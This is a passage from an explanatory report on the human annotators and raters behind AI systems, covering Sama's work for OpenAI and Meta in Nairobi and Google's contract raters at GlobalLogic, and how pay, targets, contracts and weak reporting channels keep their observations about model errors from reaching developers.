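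In *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report on 160 hours of observation at two annotation centres between June and August 2022. Team leaders tracked each person's errors and either their tasks per hour or their average time per task. These figures went into a performance score from 1 to 4, together with a "goodwill" score for matters such as flexibility and unplanned leave.

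Whenever a quality checker changed an annotator's answer, the original answer counted as an error, so the accuracy rate measured agreement with the checker. If a nurse rejected a chatbot's answer because it recommended an overdose, and a checker without medical training reversed her decision, her decision would count as an error.

Annotators can have a strong incentive to skip ambiguous tasks. Suppose an annotator has 200 clear tasks and gets 99 per cent of them right, and 20 ambiguous ones and gets 60 per cent right. If she does them all, her accuracy is about 95 per cent. If she skips the ambiguous ones, her accuracy is 99 per cent, but the client loses her judgement on the 20 tasks where it most needed a person.

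Skipping a task can be better than guessing, but the client doesn't learn why the annotator skipped it. The client could have learned something useful about its catalogue from a note that Teju and her colleagues couldn't tell a film from a game. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues didn't count how often people skipped tasks or check whether the client's model later failed on similar ones, so Teju's case shows that the incentive exists but not how much it matters.

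The figures also didn't show when annotators worked together. Annotators at one centre checked customers' bills for shops without tills, where cameras and sensors record what each person takes. When an adult came in with three children who kept picking things up, several annotators each followed one child on the video and then decided together whether the bill was right, but the system could credit only one of them with the answer.

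The daily reports to clients listed the tasks received, completed and left over, the number of annotators, and their hours. One report included a line explaining that the annotation tool had been down for three hours. Managers could evidently add written remarks, but they used this one to explain a low count. The reports had no regular place for what annotators had noticed about the data.

Managers had some good reasons to count how many tasks each annotator completed. They were responsible for projects with as many as 1,500 annotators, and a sudden fall in someone's hourly figure could reveal a broken tool or a confusing instruction within the hour. But they also had a commercial reason not to complain about clients' targets, because they negotiated them while also asking clients for more work. On one mapping project, the team found that 50 tasks an hour was realistic, while the client wanted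 60 or 70. One centre had grown in ten years from five annotators for a single client to more than 1,500, and a manager with that much business at stake might well hesitate to pass on criticism.

### How far this applies to chatbots

All of this fieldwork ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The samples are small, and the companies may not be typical. Miceli and colleagues chose firms that recruit disadvantaged workers partly because those firms were the most willing to give researchers access, and Wang and colleagues had to rely on video calls during the pandemic. The union survey of 160 US data workers is closer to current work, but a survey cannot replace observing what happens after someone asks a question.

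Some of these mechanisms should still apply to chatbot work. A vendor's manager has the same reasons to protect a contract whether the annotators label roads or rank chatbot answers, and scoring annotators on agreement with a checker discourages dissent in both kinds of work. The effect could be worse for chatbots, because anyone can recheck a label on a photograph of a car, but a generalist can't reliably check a chemist's judgement of an answer about chemistry. But some chatbot annotators, such as those on the InstructGPT project, have had far better access to the people they worked for than anyone in Sofia did. How far these findings apply to a given developer therefore depends on how it organises the work.

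### Three attempts at a remedy

Miceli and colleagues proposed that clients should keep their instructions on file and record who resolved disagreements and who decided that a label was correct. They expected resistance, because documentation takes time and companies may regard the details as trade secrets. The Spanish client with the damaged cars did regard them as trade secrets and asked the researchers not to publish its labels.

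In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) developed a similar idea into 25 questions for developers. The questions cover how a developer framed the task, chose the annotators and platform, analysed the labels and plans to maintain the dataset. For instance, a developer has to give the exact instructions and report any analysis of disagreement.

If the self-driving-car client had answered these questions, it would have had to admit that it had no direct channel to its annotators. It could still have left out the argument about dry grass. One question is about how communication with annotators influenced the work, but none requires the developer to list the annotators' objections and how it responded. The developer fills in the form, so it can answer every question honestly and still leave out an objection that never reached it.

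Díaz and colleagues illustrate the questions with an invented project in which annotators rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The team follows good practice by testing several versions of the instructions and letting annotators say what is unclear. It also excludes annotators who fail to flag certain tweets that the team considers clearly toxic. Like OpenAI's screening of its contractors, this can exclude careless or hateful raters, but it can also exclude someone who noticed something the team missed. Because the project is invented, it doesn't show whether real developers would answer the questions candidly or whether their data would improve.

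A communication channel alone may not be enough, because annotators without protection might sensibly choose not to use it. According to the same paper, clients on crowdsourcing platforms can block workers who give them feedback, without any consequence for themselves. In one survey that Díaz and colleagues cite, 94 per cent of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid.

A later project involved annotators in designing the records. *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), by Miceli and a larger group, describes two and a half years of work with data workers at companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, including 33 interviews and five design workshops. The researchers built prototypes with their intended users and drew up requirements for documents that both annotators and clients could use. This is a better starting point than a form that only the client fills in. The project didn't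 measure whether such documents led clients to change their instructions or reduced model errors.

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) presents Deblinder, a system built on reports in which people describe in their own words how a model went wrong. Developers group similar descriptions, form a hypothesis about the cause and collect more examples to test it. In the invented paracetamol case, developers could turn a few separate remarks about doses that looked too high into a test set of questions about children's medicines. This would help with rare errors that each annotator sees only once.

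Ten AI practitioners tried Deblinder in interviews and think-aloud sessions. The researchers showed that extra data from the groups developers had identified could improve a model. But they had asked people to report failures, and they did not test whether annotators with hourly targets would write such reports, whether a vendor would forward them or whether a company would change a model because of them.

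A more informative trial would take place inside a working contract. A client could let half the annotators on a project skip a task without lowering their scores if they gave a written reason, and have someone on its own staff read the reasons. After a few months, it could count how many reasons led to a new guideline or a corrected label, and compare the model's errors on those cases with its errors on cases the other half had handled as usual. The client would have to pay for the time spent writing and reading the reasons.

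## Sama in Nairobi and the end of its contracts

The annotators in Sofia, Buenos Aires and India had trouble getting a question to the client during a contract, and when a contract ends, annotators lose even that limited access. Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with most of its workers in Nairobi, abruptly stopped working for OpenAI in early 2022. Meta ended its work with Sama, also abruptly, in early 2026, and by November of that year Sama was closing.

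### Labelling text for OpenAI's filter

GPT-3 learned from text scraped from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a separate model to detect such text. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the labellers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed to TIME that the work helped to build a detector that became part of ChatGPT and to remove toxic material from training data.

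The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total. Sama divided around three dozen workers into teams focused on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The most junior received a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, about $70 more for working with explicit material, and a commission for accuracy and speed. Perrigo puts take-home pay at $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

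The two sides also disagree about the pace of work. Three workers said that Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight at 70. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long and would take most people at least four minutes to read. By the workers' figures, they hardly had time to read the longest passages, let alone write down why one was difficult.

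All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One said that managers repeatedly refused requests for individual counselling, while Sama said that everyone was entitled to it. OpenAI had believed that Sama offered individual counselling and that workers could opt out of any task without penalty, and it seems to have relied on what Sama told it about this.

Perrigo does not say what Sama told the workers about the purpose of their labels. At least one of them knew who the client was, because in early March 2022 she asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence. In the story, a villain rapes Robin, Batman's sidekick, who later begins to reciprocate. The document that records her question contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. A researcher may have answered her elsewhere. If nobody did, she had to guess, and her guess went into the data with nothing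 to distinguish it from the labels on easy passages. The detector would then have been trained on a judgment about consent that nobody at OpenAI had made.

### Why Sama stopped

Sama had already decided to end the work when she asked. In February 2022 it began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document that Perrigo reviewed lists some of them under C4, OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse.

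According to Sama, OpenAI mentioned illegal categories only after the pilot had started. Sama says its East Africa team raised concerns with executives right away, and it immediately ended the pilot and gave notice on all its other OpenAI projects. Sama also dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI calls the episode a miscommunication. It says it never wanted C4 images and did not open the ones in question, so it cannot confirm what they showed.

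Managers gave the four workers a different reason. On 14 February, TIME had published an investigation into Sama's work for Facebook, where moderators watched videos of executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The timing fits both explanations, and both may be true. The documents show that Gonzalez sent the message and that the images were delivered, but not why Sama ended the work.

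If Sama's account is right, a warning from East Africa reached people with the authority to stop the work, and they stopped it within weeks. The fieldwork from Argentina, Bulgaria and India records no response as good as this. But the warning was about possibly illegal images. An executive can recognise those as a danger to the company without knowing anything about annotation, whereas a doubt about how to label the Robin story poses no such danger.

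Sama ended the contracts eight months early and told the workers in a meeting with human resources in late February. They replied that they needed the job to provide for their families. Most moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave language work and content moderation to concentrate on images. After that, the firm had little use for what its staff had learned about judging violent text.

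### What the glasses recorded

Meta stayed on as a client for labelling images. It had first hired Sama in 2017, according to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026), a commentary by a specialist in technology and development. By 2026 the work included footage from the Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which have a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant. When the wearer says "Hey Meta" and asks what kind of plant this is, for example, the assistant captures an image to answer. According to UploadVR, the glasses sometimes detect the phrase by mistake and record something the wearer didn't intend. These accidental recordings can include video when the glasses use a feature available in the United States and Canada.

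On 27 February 2026 (TechCabal, *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*), the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa. They had spoken to more than 30 Sama employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Workers described footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and said that some of it showed bank card details. Outsiders cannot inspect the footage, so these descriptions rest on the workers' testimony.

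Some of the arrangement was public before the investigation. The Decoder notes that the terms of service let Meta process speech, images and sometimes video, and share the data with third parties, and that wearers can't switch this processing off. Meta says that the terms explain all this and that the AI mode needs the user's explicit permission. A careful reader might therefore have guessed that strangers would see some recordings, but the public learned only from the press that those strangers were watching people in bathrooms. The terms also don't help people who appear in someone else's footage. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a US lawsuit against Meta now covers these bystanders as well.

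Unlike a wrong answer about a child's medicine, this failure may not have involved any mistake by the AI model. Either the glasses recorded something they should not have, or Meta passed on footage it should have held back. The annotators were well placed to notice, but their task was to label and describe what was in the pictures. They could accurately label a clip "person, bed, lamp" even if it should never have reached them.

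### Reporting channels at Sama

Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford project that scores companies on working conditions, found that Sama had an internal grievance procedure, a whistleblowing channel and, in Kenya, open meetings called *barazas*. Fairwork published its assessment in December 2025, two months before the Swedish investigation. It gave Sama 3 points out of 10 and none for fair management, because it awards points only for measures shown to have changed practice. Workers told Fairwork's researchers that they were afraid to raise grievances.

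Sama's workers had practical reasons to hesitate before filing a grievance. Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, however long they had worked there. Contracts ran for a fixed term tied to a client's project, and between contracts workers could be "benched", waiting without pay for a renewal that might not come. If it didn't, Sama paid no severance. Sama promised to keep workers' grievance history out of renewal decisions, but Fairwork could not yet tell whether it had done so.

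Fairwork interviewed 32 workers from Kenya and Uganda, many of whom had responded to a public call, and does not claim that they represent the whole workforce. Sama agreed to take part but did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff. The company had made some improvements, such as paying workers for compulsory meetings, which workers said could fall outside their paid hours.

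Sama's 2019 dismissal of Daniel Motaung, who had led an attempt to unionise its Facebook moderators, may have added to the fear. His dismissal letter said his actions had put the relationship with Facebook at great risk, according to TIME reporting that Vota cites. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Even on Sama's account, the letter shows that the company treated an employee's conduct towards colleagues as a risk to its relationship with a client.

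This does not establish whether an annotator could have reported the glasses footage internally. Fairwork was examining employment conditions, and its examples of reportable matters are issues such as sexual harassment and maternity leave. It does not say whether the whistleblowing channel covered a client's data or whether reports made there would reach Meta. There is also no clear evidence on whether Meta had its own channel for Sama's annotators, or whether anyone complained before talking to the journalists.

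These gaps make it unclear which of two failures occurred. If nobody reported the footage, fear or the lack of a suitable channel may have kept Meta from learning what its annotators saw. But if somebody did report it, Meta or Sama knew and continued anyway, and a better channel would not have helped. Whether the law protects contractors who go to the press is a separate question.

### From empty queues to liquidation

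Grace, the annotator with more than ten years at Sama, was on the night shift when the story broke. She told Arends that around midnight Meta cleared all the queues and no more work arrived. Then a search began for whoever had talked to the journalists, and she remembers hearing, "If we find you, we are going to deal with you."

Grace is a pseudonym, and this is one person's account. Neither Meta nor Sama replied to Arends. Meta could easily check part of her account, because the tasks came through its own software, which should show when they stopped. Sims also gives it some support in *Meta contractor fires 1,100 AI trainers*, writing that employees reported having to come to work with nothing to do while Sama tightened security and looked for the sources.

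The investigation quickly had effects outside Sama. A federal lawsuit followed in the United States, and on 31 March Kenya's data protection office confirmed that it had opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026). More than 150 organisations signed a letter supporting the inquiry. British regulators were also investigating.

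On 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. It said that Meta had given formal notice to end a major engagement and that Sama had tried without success to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Not all of the 1,108 worked for Meta, but Sama said "a significant number" did, in a statement quoted in TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi*. Fairwork had counted just over 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya, so the cuts affected roughly a third of them. The laid-off workers had six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*.

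Sama said it was supporting the people affected and that they had medical cover and access to qualified counsellors. Grace said counselling was the only thing on offer, and she didn't trust the counsellors because she had seen them having lunch with top management.

Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that it had never had any indication that its work was substandard. Workers heard a different explanation, according to Grace, who says that "they" (she doesn't specify who) blamed the Swedish investigation.

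The public evidence does not establish that Meta punished the workers for speaking out, though several headlines imply it. The evidence shows that Meta ended the contract less than two months after the story appeared. Meta may have been retaliating, distancing itself from a place that regulators were investigating, as HapaKenya speculates, or responding to real faults in Sama's work. These explanations overlap, because Meta could regard a leak, or poor control over who saw intimate footage, as a failure to meet its standards. The best evidence would be Meta's notice to Sama and any audits Meta made before 27 February. Meta's explanation would be much more credible if those audits had already found serious faults, but would look like an excuse if they were clean.

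An annotator at another vendor may not wait for that evidence. She knows that people at Sama talked to journalists and that over a thousand workers there lost their jobs seven weeks later. That is enough to make her more cautious, even if the two events were unrelated.

On 9 November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that Sama was winding down its remaining business and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors that cited lawsuits. In April, former Facebook moderators were still seeking $1.6 billion in a case against Sama and Meta, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Losing the Meta contract probably hurt the company too, but how much it contributed to the closure is unclear.

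### What remains after the vendor closes

A developer that loses its vendor still keeps some of what the annotators produced. The table lists what Meta and OpenAI probably still have and what they probably don't.

| Kind of knowledge | Who probably has it now | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Finished labels | The client | Good for OpenAI, which received batches until March 2022. For Meta it rests on Grace's account that the work ran on Meta's software |
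| Logs of who did which task, and how fast | Meta, for the glasses | Grace says Meta's system tracked productivity and even bathroom breaks. For OpenAI there is no evidence |
| Written guidelines | The client, and perhaps the vendor's files | An inference, since clients normally write or approve them |
| Questions about hard cases | Partly the client | One recorded question, about Robin, with no recorded answer |
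| Reasons for difficult labels, and habits that prevent mistakes | The annotators | An inference from studies of other annotation companies |

Who holds the annotation records depends largely on whose software the annotators used. Sama had its own annotation platform, SamaHub. If a client's project ran there, the client would have received the labels, but the history of corrections and queries might have stayed with Sama. A liquidator sells assets to pay creditors, and old annotation notes, such as how to classify a damaged bumper, are unlikely to sell for much. No public evidence yet shows whether Sama's clients will recover these records or whether anyone will keep them.

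Even Meta's detailed logs would leave out some of what annotators learn. Suppose an annotator has noticed that many accidental recordings begin with the glasses lying on a bedside table and nobody asking a question, and she can often recognize one within a second or two. The logs would contain her labels for each clip and the time she took, but not this pattern, unless the form had a box for accidental recordings. An engineer could have used the pattern to stop such clips from being uploaded.

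It is hard to say how much experience the 1,108 workers took with them. Vota cites research that found an average stay of 25 months at Sama's delivery centre in 2020. If that average still applied in 2026, the workers made redundant would have had about 2,300 person-years of experience at Sama between them, with only part of it on Meta's projects and less still on the glasses.

The same research suggests that this experience raised people's later earnings. Two economists at MIT ran a trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's introductory AI course. Those who got the course and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 per cent more than the comparison group. Those who got only the course showed no gain after two and a half years. Part of the difference reflects Sama's wages, but people who had worked at Sama and then left also earned more, which the economists attribute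 to their experience there. They could not rule out that the people who left were more capable to begin with, and they did not measure knowledge about how models fail.

Those workers left one at a time. When one annotator leaves, a colleague still knows how she handled ambiguous cases and can show a newcomer, which is how many of the Indian annotators had learned. When a whole project ends, they all lose their jobs on the same day. A new vendor can get the guidelines and old labels from the client, but has to work out for itself anything they don't cover.

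The loss may still be smaller than it sounds. Guidelines and products change, so some of what the annotators knew would soon have been out of date. Meta uses other vendors, and some of their annotators may know the footage equally well. Nobody has published a comparison of the quality of Meta's or OpenAI's data before and after the Sama contracts ended, so any claim that their models got worse would be a guess.

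A developer shouldn't keep everything, either. The people in the bathroom footage would presumably want Meta to delete it. Meta could do that and still keep a written note about glasses on bedside tables, which would help its engineers without showing anyone undressed. But someone has to ask the annotators for that note before they leave.

Asking the annotators would not cost much. Two eight-hour days with the 50 most experienced, at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI once paid Sama, would come to $10,000. The same two days with all 1,108 would cost about $222,000, plus the time core staff would need to read the results. There was also time to ask. If Grace and the workers Sims cites are right, annotators on the Meta project spent much of the seven weeks between the investigation and the redundancies at their desks with no tasks. There is no sign that anyone asked them about the footage then.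 Few would have been likely to answer frankly while a search for the journalists' sources was under way in the same office.

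## Google's contract raters

Google uses the term "raters" for the annotators who assess its AI through GlobalLogic, an engineering subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi. They judge answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and from AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Unlike Sama's workforce, they live on the same continent as their client, in the United States, and they don't have the limited English of most annotators in Sofia. Many have a master's degree or a doctorate. In December 2024 they largely lost the option to skip questions they weren't qualified to judge.

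### Generalists and super raters

Google relied on raters long before it had a chatbot. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 16,000 contract raters score Google's search results, and that their scores help to test and train the rankings. Kirn Gill II, a search rater who works for the vendor Telus, describes the job in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the report on the survey of 160 US data workers. He sees the results of two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs and by page quality. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, a part of the CWA that organises employees and contractors of Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

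GlobalLogic had for years supplied "generalist raters" for search before it added "super raters" for AI products in 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost ten years, was one of the first 25 super raters. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that he graded and rewrote model answers and drafted instructions for training Google's products. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters on Google's projects in January 2025 and, after layoffs, about 1,400 in May. A union organiser estimates that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, but the real number isn't public.

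An employee-run survey in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* put average pay at $17.47 an hour for generalists and $21.85 for super raters. Some raters work for staffing firms under GlobalLogic, and Fraizer found that these raters earned about two-thirds of what their colleagues did.

The title "super rater" mostly reflects a degree, and GlobalLogic doesn't seem to have matched questions to raters' subjects. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in specific areas of biology, but only one task ever separated the experts from everyone else.

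Raters also have little time. A worker for Digitive, one of the staffing firms, said she checked facts all day with five minutes for each task. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater, said in an interview that when raters didn't know something, GlobalLogic told them to ask Gemini instead of spending an hour on their own research. This instruction is seriously flawed if Gemini also wrote the answer under review. In the invented overdose case, a rater who asked the same model about the toddler's dose might get 720 milligrams again, and her rating would look like independent confirmation.

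Giving raters more time for difficult questions would cost little. A rater who spends five minutes on each task completes 96 in an eight-hour day. Doubling the time for five of them would add 25 minutes, or about $9 a day at a super rater's average wage.

### The rule on skipping

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or maths. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if it was missing a large part of the information or contained harmful content that required a special consent form. TechCrunch reported this from internal guidance, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Techzine's *Google’s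 Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that the change came from Google and that GlobalLogic passed it on. It gives the example of a rater with no scientific background, who could previously have skipped a question about cardiology.

One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It said the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because the company asks people to rate only what they understand.

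The new rule could be an improvement, because a Google rater now has to write down when she lacks the expertise to judge an answer. When Teju and her colleagues in India skipped a product they couldn't identify, the client never learned why. But the note helps only if Google uses it. Suppose 100 raters see the 720-milligram answer and 10 of them recognise the overdose. If those 10 give it 1 out of 5 and the other 90 skip it, its average is 1. If the 90 instead give it 4 for its clear layout, the average rises to 3.7. A separate accuracy score, which the 90 could leave blank, would still be 1. Google hasn't said in its public replies whether it keeps the scores separate or who reads the notes.

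### What an average can hide

Google also told Engadget that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. This is plausible for a single rating, but ratings could still have a good deal of indirect influence. Rankings by OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, for example, affected the chatbot through a reward model trained on them. According to Rijo, scores in Search contribute to training as well as testing. GlobalLogic's raters also rewrote answers, and Google's statement doesn't cover what happens to the rewritten text.

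Averaging many ratings removes random mistakes, such as one tired rater's slip, but not mistakes that raters share because they have the same five minutes, the same guideline and the same advice to ask Gemini.

The average rating also hides rare failures. If one answer in 2,000 contains a dangerous dose and gets 1 instead of 5, the average falls by 0.002. Google could reasonably use the average to decide which of two versions of Gemini is better, but would learn almost nothing about the dose. For accuracy, the company pointed to FACTS Grounding, a test it had released that week, which checks whether an answer is accurate according to the material supplied with the question. That is useful when the material is right, but if the parent pasted in a leaflet's daily maximum as a single dose, a model that repeated the error could still pass.

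### The union's survey

AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran their survey between April and July 2025. They tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

| Subject | What respondents answered | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 15% found it highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective | Their own opinion, with no test of skill |
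| Tasks beyond their training | 46% got them several times a week or more, another 37% at least monthly, and 13% never | The report's headline figure of 87% "regularly" counts everyone who didn't answer "never" |
| Time limits | 69% had to meet average task times, and over half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work | At least a third of the whole sample |
| Performance measures | 14% found them completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear | The published options include no "mostly clear" |
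| Non-disclosure agreements | No percentage | Evidence from comments only, for instance that the agreements make it hard to describe the job on a CV |

These percentages don't describe all US data workers. Nobody knows how many people saw the survey and ignored it, and those with a grievance were more likely to spend time on it, especially when a union was asking. Others may have stayed away because they feared breaking a non-disclosure agreement. The published figures also don't separate Google's raters from other workers, and some are inconsistent. The share of independent contractors, for example, is 23 per cent in one place and 19 per cent in another.

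OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors was probably biased in the other direction, because the company that paid them was asking the questions. Neither survey can show how common a problem is. The union's survey is more useful as a source of specific claims that Google could check. More than 60 per cent of its respondents said they skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and a third said they did so often, every week. According to a Telus worker, Google's rating software times each task, so Google should be able to see from its logs how often raters run out of time and on which subjects.

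### What raters noticed

In May 2024 AI Overviews advised some users to put glue on pizza, one of several answers that were widely ridiculed. The union's report doesn't discuss those errors, so it doesn't show whether raters had seen anything similar before the launch, but it does include raters' accounts of other failures. One GlobalLogic worker on a Google project said the public didn't know how unreliable the models were, or how much raters did to save the companies from embarrassment. The worker thought the products weren't ready for release.

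An evaluator in Arkansas, who worked for GlobalLogic through the staffing firm Cynet, gave the more specific example of a model stating that ginkgo, a herbal supplement, could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause. The evaluator called this "completely false", but the American Academy of Neurology's 2013 guideline found that a ginkgo extract probably does help. The model's answer may have been overconfident, or dangerous for a patient who then put off seeing a doctor, but it had some basis. A neurologist could have explained this. A conscientious rater without that training could easily have marked the answer too low or too high, and Google could not have learned what was wrong with it by averaging such ratings.

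Raters had few ways to report what they noticed. Some told AWU-CWA and TechEquity they were frustrated that they couldn't give detailed feedback that might improve the tool. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97 per cent accuracy using guidelines that didn't cover the range of answers in the queue. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic stopped its content moderators from asking one another too many questions while holding them to the same 97 per cent standard. This makes errors harder to find, because a rater who sees something odd can't easily ask whether anyone else has seen it.

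A generalist rater named Alex compared the job to being a lifeguard, there to make sure nothing bad happens, according to IANS's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*. Lifeguards can order people out of the water, but nothing in the raters' accounts suggests they had similar authority over a release. It is also unclear how often GlobalLogic forwarded their concerns to Google, or how many of their notes Google's engineers read, if any.

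Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, another Google vendor, said that her team had to correct all the mistakes an AI writing tool made before its text reached the client. The client got better text but saw only the mistakes the writers had missed. When it complained about one, the writers had to search old versions to prove that the tool had introduced it.

### Raters who objected to their conditions

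On 21 January 2025, Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company restricted the channels. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a recording in which a manager encouraged staff to share memes but not content that "feels negative", and said that talk about money and benefits was better kept to one-on-one conversations. Levario complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 am the following Monday, and by 1 pm Levario had lost his job. He says the company told him he had broken the new policy.

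Michael Bailey, another super rater, recorded a disciplinary meeting about his efforts to organise colleagues and shared the audio in a private union chat. GlobalLogic fired him after a team leader got into the chat and found the recording, according to Fraizer. It also fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union. GlobalLogic declined to comment on these accounts. Earlier, in June 2023, the union filed charges for six raters who worked on Search and Bard, as Gemini was then called. Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) links their dismissal to public statements about working conditions.

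These disputes were about pay, conditions and union activity, and they don't show that GlobalLogic punished anyone for reporting a bad answer from Gemini. The restrictions could still have discouraged such reports, because the channels were one of the few places where remote workers could compare what they had seen. A rater who wanted to post about several wrong medical answers would have had to guess whether the post would count as negative.

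According to IANS's summary of Wired's reporting, more than 200 contractors lost their jobs in August 2025, in at least two rounds and with little or no warning. AFP (2025) puts the number at almost 250 and dates the dismissals to September. Either figure is roughly a sixth of the raters GlobalLogic had in May. Lauzon learned of his dismissal by email on 15 August, and when he asked why, he was told it was a "ramp-down on the project". The interview in which he described being told to ask Gemini came out five days later, so its publication can't have caused his dismissal.

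Workers suspected that the layoffs were retaliation for their complaints and union activity. Falling demand is also possible, since GlobalLogic had already laid off hundreds of raters early in the year. One Digitive worker said that some tasks involved rating how well AI rated other AI, and a developer that automates rating will need fewer raters. The best test would be to compare dismissal rates for union supporters and other raters on the same projects. Falling demand alone wouldn't explain a much higher rate among supporters. Working directly for the developer would not necessarily have been safer, since xAI laid off its own annotators that September.

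### Who counts as the employer

When reporters asked about Levario's dismissal, a Google spokesperson replied, "These individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet." Google says that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct but that Hitachi is responsible for the raters' employment conditions. The union disagrees with Google about who is responsible for contract staff in general. Under US labour law, a company can be a joint employer of a vendor's workers if it exercises enough control over them. It is then liable for their treatment and must negotiate with their union, as Fortune's *Union accuses Google of retaliating against workers for organizing* (2023) explains.

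The first important test involved staff of the vendor Cognizant who worked on YouTube Music in Austin, Texas. In January 2024 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, ordered Google and Cognizant to bargain with them as joint employers. Part of the evidence was a 2019 Google policy that required suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance, which the board treated as a form of control over the workers.

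*Google scraps minimum wage, benefits rules for suppliers and staffing firms* (Wiessner, 2024) reports that Google dropped the policy in April 2024 and limited vendor workers' access to its internal systems. A spokesperson said the changes would help Google comply with shifting labour rules and make clear that it had never employed its suppliers' staff. The spokesperson added that most suppliers operate in states with a minimum wage of at least $15. Gill was earning $14 an hour in Missouri in 2025.

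Google's decent pay standard was used as evidence against the company, so Google removed it. Owners of petrochemical plants have a similar reason to avoid close involvement with contract workers. For the raters, the limits on system access may matter more than the pay rule, because people who can't open the client's systems have fewer ways to look up earlier errors or record new ones.

The legal risk doesn't justify ignoring their reports, though. Reading a note about ginkgo concerns Google's own product, unlike setting wages, which affects the terms of someone's employment. Google's lawyers have reason to be careful about close supervision or daily conversations between engineers and raters, which might count as evidence of control. But Google already tells raters which prompts they may skip. It could add a box for suspected dangerous errors to the same form and have its own staff read the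 entries without deciding anyone's pay or hours.

The Cognizant case ended without a final decision on whether Google was a joint employer. Google's contract for the Austin team expired in February 2024, a month after the bargaining order, and the work moved overseas. In April 2025 a federal appeals court ruled the dispute moot and threw out the joint-employer finding, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025). The judges noted that the contract had expired on its own terms and that neither company had argued the case was moot, though both had wanted the board's order thrown out. The workers had won a vote and a bargaining order, but they lost their old jobs and never got a contract with Google.

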